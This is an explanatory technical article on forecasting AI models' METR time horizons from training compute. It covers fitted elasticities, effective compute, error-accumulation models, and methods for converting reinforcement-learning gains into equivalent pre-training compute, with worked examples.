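# Forecasting the time horizons of reasoning models from the compute trend before reinforcement learning

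## Time horizons, training compute and reinforcement learning

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. It puts models with very different abilities on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

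Over those six years, the compute used to train the leading models grew at least ten-thousandfold, and their time horizons rose roughly as a power of that compute. A forecaster who trusts this relation can estimate a new model's horizon from the size of its training run. Since late 2024, however, developers have put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, which was almost absent from the training of models in the older data. One way to account for RL is to count it as more of the earlier kind of training and move the model along the same curve.

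### How METR measures a horizon

The original suite, TH1, has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Seven research-engineering tasks take eight hours each, and a few others take longer, up to 30 hours.

METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time. Each model then makes about eight attempts at each task (six in METR's more recent evaluations), working inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, METR sets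 the pass mark at human performance.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve. With natural logarithms, it equals h divided by 4^(1/β).

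Suppose an invented model makes eight attempts at each of five tasks.

| Human time for the task | Successes | Probability on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 min 45 s | 8 of 8 | 92% |
| 15 min | 5 of 8 | 78% |
| 1 hour | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 8 | 22% |
| 16 hours | 0 of 8 | 8% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 60 minutes and β of about 0.9, which gives a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. No task in the table takes 13 minutes, so that number comes from the curve alone. The gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

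Reading a horizon off a curve can give odd results when the points do not lie close to the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate on tasks of about that length, and the odds on a single task can be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the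 rest. The human times used for comparison are those of people new to the job, who can be much slower than people who know it. When METR gave contractors some issues from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

METR (2026) puts the error bars on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, wider for recent models, and notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. For a forecaster, though, errors that change the slope of the relation between horizon and compute matter much more than errors that scale every horizon equally. If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would double but the slope would stay the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, and Kwa and colleagues suspect there is one. On the longest tasks, more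 than half of the human attempts often failed, and METR averaged only the successes, so the recorded lengths are probably too short. If so, horizons have risen faster than measured.

A change of task suite can also shift the scale, so a fit should use only one version. METR released a larger suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, and considers readings above 16 hours on it unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update in November.

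### Two stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Outsiders can easily estimate the compute this takes if they know the size of the model and of the text. They usually assume six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Because compute figures are so large, people compare them by orders of magnitude, or powers of ten.

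In the RL stage, the model attempts problems whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, instead of imitating text. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. A reasoning model is a model that has learned in this way to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. When the model is in use, each token of that chain takes computation, which counts as inference compute rather than training compute.

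OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale RL with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* quotes OpenAI as saying that o1 improved both with more RL and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI also said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pre-training. It released the full o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes on TH1, in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025.

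Forecasters could easily account for the change if developers published how much compute they used. Outside estimates of training compute exist for the older models, and the forum post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* paired them with METR's horizons to draw the first version of the curve. A later commenter on the post dismissed its data as no longer relevant, because nobody outside the companies has accurate compute figures for the recent closed models. Forecasters can therefore fit the curve either to GPT-2 through GPT-4, which predate reasoning models, or to the open models whose compute is known.

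Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, calls the public information on RL compute "sparse". It infers from an OpenAI chart that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, but o1's figure is unknown, so the ratio does not give an absolute amount. Among the few models with usable figures, the RL stage ranged from under 0.01% of pre-training compute to about 20%. Benchmark scores do not reveal the amount either, since some models with little RL compute scored well, partly because they had first been trained on reasoning written by other models. It is also unclear what to count as RL compute, because developers run many trial experiments before the final RL run. Counting FLOP can also understate the machine time RL uses, because chips generating long answers are moving data much of the time.

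This uncertainty affects the forecast dates. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if RL has driven the recent rise in horizons, the pace of growth depends on how fast developers are scaling RL now and how long they can continue.

### Elasticity and effective compute

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If both axes are logarithmic, any relation of the form H ∝ C^γ, where H is the horizon and C is training compute, becomes a straight line with slope γ. The exponent γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, which means that one per cent more compute makes the horizon about γ per cent longer. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^γ. If γ is 0.5, a round number near the lower published estimates, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long, and a horizon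 ten times as long requires a hundred times the compute.

Time horizons depend on training methods as well as raw compute, and those methods improve. Qwen2 72B, an open Chinese model, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Forecasters therefore multiply raw compute C by a factor A for better algorithms and data, and call the product A·C effective compute. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice the FLOP.

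Why should the relation be a power law, and not some other rising curve? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the bare assumption that the horizon is some smooth function of effective compute, H = F(A·C). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth rate of H = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where γ might still vary with A·C. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did compute. Whitfill and colleagues further assume that algorithmic progress feeds on the compute that companies spend on experiments, which makes A grow steadily as well. If the left side and the bracket are both constant, γ must be constant too, and a function with constant elasticity is a power law.

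The argument depends on that steady growth. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, and the paper does not claim that the pattern must hold after 2025. The pattern already fits somewhat less well at the end of the period. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, one of the reasoning models in question, was above the long-run trend by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

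### The formula and its assumptions

Adding RL to the power law gives the method in one line:

H = a(A·k·C)^γ

H is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the multiplier for better algorithms and data. The new symbol, k, is the compute-equivalent gain from RL, which is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. A model without RL has k = 1. The constant a sets the overall level and depends on the choice of units, and γ is the elasticity.

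The effect of RL can easily be counted twice here. For a reasoning model, C should exclude R, the compute spent on RL, because k already includes RL's contribution. If A is estimated from a period that includes reasoning models, it probably also includes some of the gain from RL.

If γ is again 0.5 and RL has the same effect as a ninefold increase in pre-training compute (k = 9), a model's horizon triples, for example from 10 minutes after pre-training to 30 minutes after RL. Conversely, a forecaster who sees the horizon triple and believes that γ is 0.5 concludes that k is 9. Because k here is the square of the ratio of the two horizons, k is wrong by a factor of four if the measured ratio is wrong by a factor of two.

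Three assumptions sit inside the formula, and each can fail without the others.

1. RL leaves γ unchanged. On a log-log chart RL may carry a model further along the line, but it may not tilt the line. Kwa and colleagues see reasons for doubt in both directions. RL may lengthen horizons more cheaply than pre-training does, or the gains of 2024 and 2025 may have been a one-time boost from easy improvements. A one-time boost would fit the formula well enough, as a k that rises and then stops. What would break it is a lasting difference in the return on each further tenfold of compute.

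2. A single factor k can express what RL does. More pre-training tends to improve a model across the board, whereas RL works best where a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring, so a k estimated from them probably flatters RL as a guide to other work. METR's November update gives some support to that suspicion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff thought useful, even as horizons on checkable work kept growing.

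3. Thinking time is either fixed or counted. The formula has no term for inference compute, yet a reasoning model's horizon depends on how much it may write. The effect can be large. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without any chain of thought, and found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, with a doubling roughly every year since 2019. Those tests used other tasks than METR's, so one cannot simply subtract one horizon from the other, but three minutes is very far from the hours that METR measures when models may reason at length. If a forecaster lets thinking time grow from one model to the next and does not count it, the gain ends up in k and passes for better training.

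### The steps of a forecast

1. Collect horizons and compute estimates for models from before large-scale RL, all on one version of METR's suite. Plot log H against log C and fit a line. Its slope is γ only if A stayed the same across the models; otherwise better algorithms are mixed into it.
2. Estimate k by comparing a reasoning model with the model it grew out of, or with a close relative that had no such RL.
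3. Check whether a further tenfold of RL compute adds as much as the last one did. If it adds less, k cannot keep rising at its recent pace.
4. Decide how to treat inference compute: compare models at equal thinking budgets, or give longer thinking a factor of its own.
5. Project C, A and k forward separately, each with a range, and put them into the formula to get a horizon for each date.
6. Set the result beside the horizons that METR goes on to measure. Where they disagree, find out which of the three assumptions failed before changing any number.

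## Fitting the relation between compute and horizon on earlier models

A forecaster needs two numbers for each model: its horizon, from METR, and an estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates. The fit itself is an ordinary least-squares line with x = log C and y = log H, and its slope is

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the models.

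Errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line, and they flatten it more when the models cover a narrower range of compute. If the errors are typically about a factor of two and the models are evenly spread over four powers of ten, the fitted slope comes out about 6% too low. Over a single power of ten, it comes out at roughly half its true value. Old, small models are therefore worth including, even though nobody uses them any more.

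The age of the earlier models limits the choice of task suite. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some models were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold (METR, 2026). A fit that goes back to 2019 therefore has to use TH1 values for every model. This probably has little effect on the fit, since most of the new estimates lie within the confidence intervals of the old ones.

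### The slopes of 2025

The 2025 LessWrong post that first drew the curve used all the models with figures for both compute and horizon. It found a slope of 0.694, so ten times the compute went with a horizon about five times as long (10^0.694 ≈ 4.9). A second fit in the post used only four OpenAI models, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These points lay much closer to a line, and the slope fell to 0.509, or about 3.2 times the horizon for ten times the compute.

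GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes, which is 120 times as long. At the lower slope of 0.509, that increase corresponds to about 12,000 times the compute.

A close fit to four points is weaker evidence than it looks. Four points leave two degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval for the slope extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, compared with about 2 in a large sample. The two slopes also give very different forecasts. If compute grows by another factor of 10,000, a slope of 0.694 multiplies the horizon by about 600 and a slope of 0.509 by about 110.

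### Why neither slope is γ

The models in these fits differ in their algorithms as well as in their compute. Without RL, the formula in logarithms is

log H = log a + γ log A + γ log C

and a regression on log C alone leaves out log A. If A had nothing to do with C, the omission would only add scatter. But developers trained the models with the most compute last, using the best methods they had by then, so the line credits compute with gains that came from better algorithms. If A grew steadily alongside compute, the fitted slope is

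γ × (1 + growth rate of A / growth rate of C)

which is always larger than γ. The post's author saw this and put the fivefold gain down to ten times the compute together with some unknown improvement in algorithms.

One can guess the size of the correction from software's share of horizon growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems speeding up AI research, puts that share at 46%, with a range from 31% to 71%. If compute accounts for the other 54%, γ is 0.54 times the fitted slope, or about 0.37 from the fit over all models and 0.27 from the GPT models. Over the full range of software shares, the GPT slope gives a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. These figures are rough, because a share estimated for the whole frontier may not suit four particular models, but the correction is clearly not small.

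METR mostly tests models that were at or near the frontier when they came out, so compute and release date rise together, and adding more models of this kind would not solve the problem. In the post's data, horizons correlated better with release date than with compute. One commenter attributed this to the selection of frontier models and expected compute to predict horizons much better among models of many sizes built with equally good methods.

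The fit over all models is also flawed because it includes reasoning models. A different commenter noticed that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lie above a line through the four GPT models, as they should if RL lengthens horizons. A forecaster wants to measure k by how far a reasoning model lies above the line, but including reasoning models in the fit moves the line toward them, which shrinks that distance.

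Including a reasoning model in the fit can greatly lower the estimate of k, as an invented example shows. Suppose four models trained with 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP have horizons exactly on a line of slope 0.5. A reasoning model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training has three times the horizon that the line predicts, which means a k of 9. If the forecaster includes this fifth model in the regression, the slope rises to 0.56 and the model's horizon is only twice what the new line predicts. The estimate of k falls to 3.4 because the baseline now includes part of the reasoning model's gain. The fit should therefore exclude R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even if there are few other data points.

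The post's author later set the data aside, partly for lack of compute figures for recent closed models and partly because horizons had been rising faster since models began to use long chains of thought. That faster rise rules out reading the horizons of today's models straight off the line. It matters less here because the line is meant to show what horizons would have been without RL, so models from before RL are the right ones to fit. However, there are only four GPT models, and four points cannot separate C from A.

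### A test with the algorithms held fixed

Whitfill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within a family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that the developer trained by nearly the same methods. Within a family, A is close to constant, so the slope of log H on log C should be γ. If the relation is a power law, each family's points should also lie on a straight line, and the lines of different families should be parallel.

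The regression fits one slope to all 30 points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark to account for differences in level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation remaining after the constants (R² = 0.906), across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The horizons are the weak part of the test. The researchers ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. They inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The 30 points also represent fewer than 30 models, because each model appears once for every benchmark, each time with the same compute. The researchers count their evidence as two scale-ups.

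The largest models also fell somewhat below the line. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that this has to do with how Meta trained the Llama family. Every Llama 3.1 model saw the same body of text. From the version with 8 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, compute rose about fiftyfold, and all of the increase came from parameters. A widely used formula, named after the model Chinchilla, relates a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) to both ingredients:

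L = L₀ + P/N^p + Q/D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model can get below. The other letters are constants. When D is fixed, the last term is too, and each added parameter reduces the loss by less.

Frontier developers have probably kept parameters and data in closer balance. To make the families comparable with frontier models, Whitfill and colleagues calculated each model's loss from the formula, then found the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best balance of parameters and data. With this adjusted compute on the horizontal axis, R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity is about 0.454.

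| Slope | Models in the fit | Algorithms | Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by | Compute needed for ten times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.694 | All with both figures, including reasoning models | Improve along the line | 4.9 | 28 times |
| 0.509 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Improve along the line | 3.2 | 92 times |
| 0.454 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Nearly fixed within each family | 2.8 | 160 times |

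Some flattening remained after the adjustment. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve whose elasticity varies in proportion to C^ρ, where ρ = 0 gives the power law. The best value of ρ was negative, and R² rose to 0.972. An extra parameter never makes a fit worse, and the paper treats this result as weak evidence, but even a slight bend adds up over a long extrapolation. For example, if ρ were −0.05 (an invented value), the elasticity would fall by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 0.454 to 0.29 after four such increases.

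With γ in hand, one can also work backwards to the pace of algorithmic progress:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of H) / γ − growth rate of C

Whitfill and colleagues estimate about a 3.5-fold increase per year. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, because γ is in the denominator, where a modest error makes a large difference.

This estimate is hard to reconcile with the GPT fit. If A grew 3.5-fold a year during the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it rose about 150-fold in all. Effective compute then grew by 6.3 powers of ten, compared with 4.1 for physical compute alone, so a 120-fold rise in the horizon implies a γ of only about 0.33. Perhaps 0.454 is too high for the earlier models, or perhaps algorithms improved more slowly in those years, but there is too little data to tell.

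### Why errors could produce a power law

The argument from steady growth gives no reason why extra compute should lengthen horizons in this particular way. A simple model of errors does. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the attempt. The probability of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln 2 / ε

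Reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, although the improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would hardly show on a test of single steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the horizon as ln s / ln p for a success rate s and a step accuracy p. They point out that horizons can grow exponentially even as the gains in step accuracy get smaller.

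*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives how the error rate ε depends on compute from the scaling laws of pre-training, in which the part of the loss above the floor, L, falls as a power of compute, C^−α. A model produces the right token with a probability of about e^−L and T right tokens in a row with probability e^−LT, so its chance of an error is about LT when LT is small. The error rate therefore also falls as C^−α, and the horizon, ln 2 / ε, rises as C^α, a power law whose elasticity γ equals α.

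Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, which means that α is about 0.15. Ten times the compute would then lengthen a horizon by a factor of only 1.4, but Whitfill and colleagues found a factor of 2.8. The derivation makes the straight line plausible, but it isn't a reliable source for the value of γ.

The gap could have several causes. The loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, most of which have nothing to do with finishing a programming task, so the errors that matter may fall faster than the average. A failure may also take more than one mistake. If an attempt fails only when the model makes an error and then overlooks it, and both probabilities fall as C^−0.15, their product falls as C^−0.3. Finally, the horizons inferred from benchmarks may exaggerate the effect of size.

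The derivation assumes that every step is equally risky, that every error is fatal, and that the number of steps is proportional to the time a human takes. The last assumption is needed because METR measures tasks in minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, expresses the same idea in terms of time. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord found that such curves fit METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curves, with one fewer parameter, and took this as a hint that models were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

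Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant risk with a task that required no planning and no knowledge from training. Each model received a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then got one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the corresponding numbers. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models kept the total accurately for more turns, with no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing.

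Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, models did somewhat worse than at the start even when the history had no errors, and the more errors it contained, the worse they did. Errors in the history also hurt larger models, but not models that wrote out their reasoning. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100.

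This is a reason to be cautious about the forecast. Training a model to reason appears to change how its errors accumulate, but the derivation assumes that it doesn't.

The pattern may be the reverse on METR's tasks, which involve software engineering rather than adding up numbers. Ord later dropped his assumption of a constant risk and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure probably falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that horizon curves cannot show this. If each task in a suite had its own constant risk, high for some tasks and low for others, successes on the long tasks would come mostly from those with a low risk. The curve for the whole suite would then flatten just as it would if the risk fell during each task.

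The elasticity also depends on how risk accumulates over a task. Suppose the accumulated risk after n steps grows as ε·n^m, so that each step is safer than the one before if m is below 1 and riskier if m is above 1. The 50% horizon is then (ln 2 / ε)^(1/m), which is still a power law in compute, but with an exponent of α/m. An m of 0.7 would raise the exponent from 0.15 to 0.22.

Zhao tries to estimate m from repeated attempts at the same task, which carry information that a single curve lacks. For five frontier models on TH1, the results suggest that m is above 1, under assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. An m above 1 would lower the predicted elasticity to below 0.15, further from 0.454. But human time may be a loose measure of task difficulty, which could produce the same result, and on TH1.1 the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A forecaster only needs m to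 be the same for the models in the fit and the models in the forecast, and does not need to know its value. The running-total experiment gives some reason to doubt that m is the same for both groups.

Recovery from errors would do more damage to the derivation. Let r be the share of its errors that a model notices and repairs. Only the rest are fatal, so the horizon becomes

n ≈ ln 2 / (ε(1 − r))

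If a model with an error rate of 1% learns to repair nine errors in ten, its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its step accuracy stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.454, the same gain from pre-training would take about 160 times the compute.

A skill that RL teaches once raises only k, but if r keeps rising with more RL, the elasticity may change too. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapt to mistakes markedly better than a GPT-4 version from November 2023, so r has changed over time. In practice, repairs take time and sometimes introduce new errors, which would limit the gain.

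### Choosing γ for the forecast

Applying a slope fitted on physical compute to effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice, because the slopes of 0.694 and 0.509 already include the progress that accompanied growing compute. If C and A each rise tenfold, a slope of 0.694 predicts a horizon 4.9 times as long when applied to physical compute, but 24 times as long when applied to the hundredfold rise in effective compute. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from models with the same algorithms, so it applies to A·C and predicts a horizon 8.1 times as long.

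So in H = a(A·k·C)^γ, γ should be 0.454 or another estimate with the algorithms held fixed. A forecaster who prefers the GPT slope has to set A to 1. The forecast then assumes that algorithms will keep improving in step with compute, at the same ratio as between 2019 and 2023. That is a strong assumption, because developers may spend their compute quite differently over the forecast period.

The case for the fixed-algorithm value of the elasticity γ is even stronger when the forecaster compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, because the two differ only in the later training. If RL triples the horizon, a γ of 0.454 gives a k of about 11, while 0.694 would give less than 5. With a γ of 0.33, the value obtained from the GPT models if algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, k is about 28. Because the evidence is thin, it is better to use a range of about 0.3 to 0.5 for γ throughout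 the calculation than to treat 0.454 as precise.

### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is close to an ideal test. It was a large pre-training run without RL for reasoning, and it is not one of the four GPT models or a member of the Llama or Qwen families. Forum comments put its horizon at 30 to 40 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) documents the lower figure, giving METR's result as "around 30 minutes".

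METR had only seven days with an earlier checkpoint of the model and ran what the card calls quick experiments, in a scaffold that suited o1. The finished model might have done better in a scaffold suited to it. The measurement also predates METR's paper on the method, so it may not match TH1 exactly.

A larger obstacle is that OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. It calls GPT-4.5 its largest language model and says it improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken at face value, the phrase refers to better methods, so it describes A, not C.

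This test assumes that A and C each rose tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Starting from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, the slopes predict the following horizons for GPT-4.5.

| Slope | Applied to | Predicted horizon for GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.454 | Effective compute, 100 times GPT-4's | 32 minutes |
| 0.509 | Physical compute, 10 times GPT-4's | 13 minutes |
| 0.694 | Physical compute, 10 times GPT-4's | 20 minutes |
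| 0.694 | Effective compute, 100 times GPT-4's (the mistake described above) | 98 minutes |

The predicted 32 minutes is close to the measured 30, but the prediction assumes a tenfold rise in compute, which is a guess. If a prediction passes when it is within a factor of two of the measurement, an elasticity of 0.454 passes for any increase in physical compute between about 2 and 39 times. The test would have caught a badly wrong elasticity, but it cannot distinguish 0.4 from 0.5.

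GPT-4.5 shows that horizons were still growing with pre-training in early 2025. Its horizon was about 30 minutes, up from about 4, without any RL for reasoning. METR estimates 39 minutes for o1, which did have such training, but the error bars are a factor of two, so the two models are hard to tell apart.

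## Converting reinforcement learning into equivalent pre-training compute

OpenAI reached similar time horizons with GPT-4.5, through more pre-training, and with o1, through RL on a model that was probably the smaller GPT-4o. To put o1 on the same curve as GPT-4.5, a forecaster has to decide how much extra pre-training its RL was worth. One method adds the operations used for RL to those used for pre-training, which gives a k close to 1. The other estimates how much pre-training would have produced the same improvement, which gives a k of around 10.

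### Adding RL operations to the total

If an RL operation were worth as much as a pre-training operation, effective compute would be A(C + R), where R is RL compute, and k would be 1 + R/C. This method requires an estimate of R but no benchmark scores.

DeepSeek's R1 was an early test case because the company had published much of its training recipe. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). In each step of RL, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens this involved:

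8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 trillion tokens

The estimate allows 8 floating-point operations per active parameter for each token, 4 to generate the token and 4 to train on it. Reinforcement learning then takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 20% of pre-training compute. Adding this to pre-training multiplies compute by k = 1.2. If the time horizon scales as compute to the power γ = 0.454, it should rise by only about 9%.

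The actual amount of RL was smaller than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI had taken the numbers of questions and answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers instead of 65,536. It also reports that R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1 that Epoch AI's calculation describes, took 101,000 H800 chip-hours. Even running continuously at the top speed Epoch AI assumes for an H800, the chips could not have performed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

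With 512 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer, R1's 10,400 RL steps come to 21 billion tokens and about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training compute. The answers grew longer late in the run, so the true share is probably higher, but it is hard to reach an estimate above 1%. If RL compute is simply added to pre-training compute, RL would have lengthened R1's horizon by less than half a percent.

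RL clearly improved DeepSeek's model more than 1% more pre-training would have, or even 20% more. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model by RL alone, so comparing scores before and after isolates the effect of RL. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Adding RL compute to pre-training compute underestimates the effect of a new technique because it treats RL as more pre-training. With γ below 1, each further operation of pre-training adds less to the horizon than the one before, and V3's pre-training had already used 3 × 10^24 operations. RL on checkable problems had barely begun, so its first operations brought large returns. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". RL also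 changes habits that more text might improve only slowly. By the end of its training, R1-Zero used words such as "wait" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start.

An experiment on small models also suggests that pre-training and RL operations are not interchangeable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took models of 20 million to 680 million parameters at several stages of pre-training and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on RL. For the smallest model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If the operations were interchangeable, every split would do equally well. At the best split, the last operation of each kind improves performance by about the same amount, so adding RL compute to pre-training compute would be roughly right for small changes around that point. It would still miss the larger gains from earlier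 RL operations.

The sum is probably a lower bound on k. A developer that uses chips for RL presumably expects a larger gain than from using them for more pre-training, unless it has run out of good text.

### The compute-equivalent gain

In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores and training compute for a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
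2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of pre-training compute.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much pre-training would produce it.
4. Divide that amount by the compute of the base model. The result is k.

Suppose, for an invented benchmark, that the curve is

score = σ(ln(10^x) / ln 10 − 25)

where x is the power of ten of the training compute, so that the expression in brackets is simply x − 25. A base model with 10^25 FLOP scores 50%. If its reasoning version scores 73%, the curve gives 10^26 FLOP, and k is 10.

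The same curve is much less reliable near its top. Raising the score from 95% to 97% more than triples k, from about 880 to about 3,000, while raising it from 71% to 73% changes k by only about a quarter. A benchmark on which the reasoning model scores close to the maximum is therefore a poor choice. Very large values of k also correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for them.

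On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found a k of about 9 for o1. It repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, with several versions of o1 and o3. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI couldn't do the calculation for most other model families because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates.

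A k of 10 implies a horizon 2.8 times as long at γ = 0.454. With γ from 0.3 to 0.5, the multiple is between 2 and 3.2. The range for k matters more, since a k of 1 leaves the horizon unchanged and a k of 100 makes it 8 times as long.

Epoch AI's curve runs through GPT models of different ages, so it has the same flaw as the slopes of 2025. It overstates how much pre-training compute improved the models, and so understates how much would be needed to match o1. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have underestimated k for this reason. The earlier correction to the GPT slope attributed only 54% of the progress to compute. If the same share applies to this curve, a measured k of 9 becomes 9^(1/0.54), or about 58.

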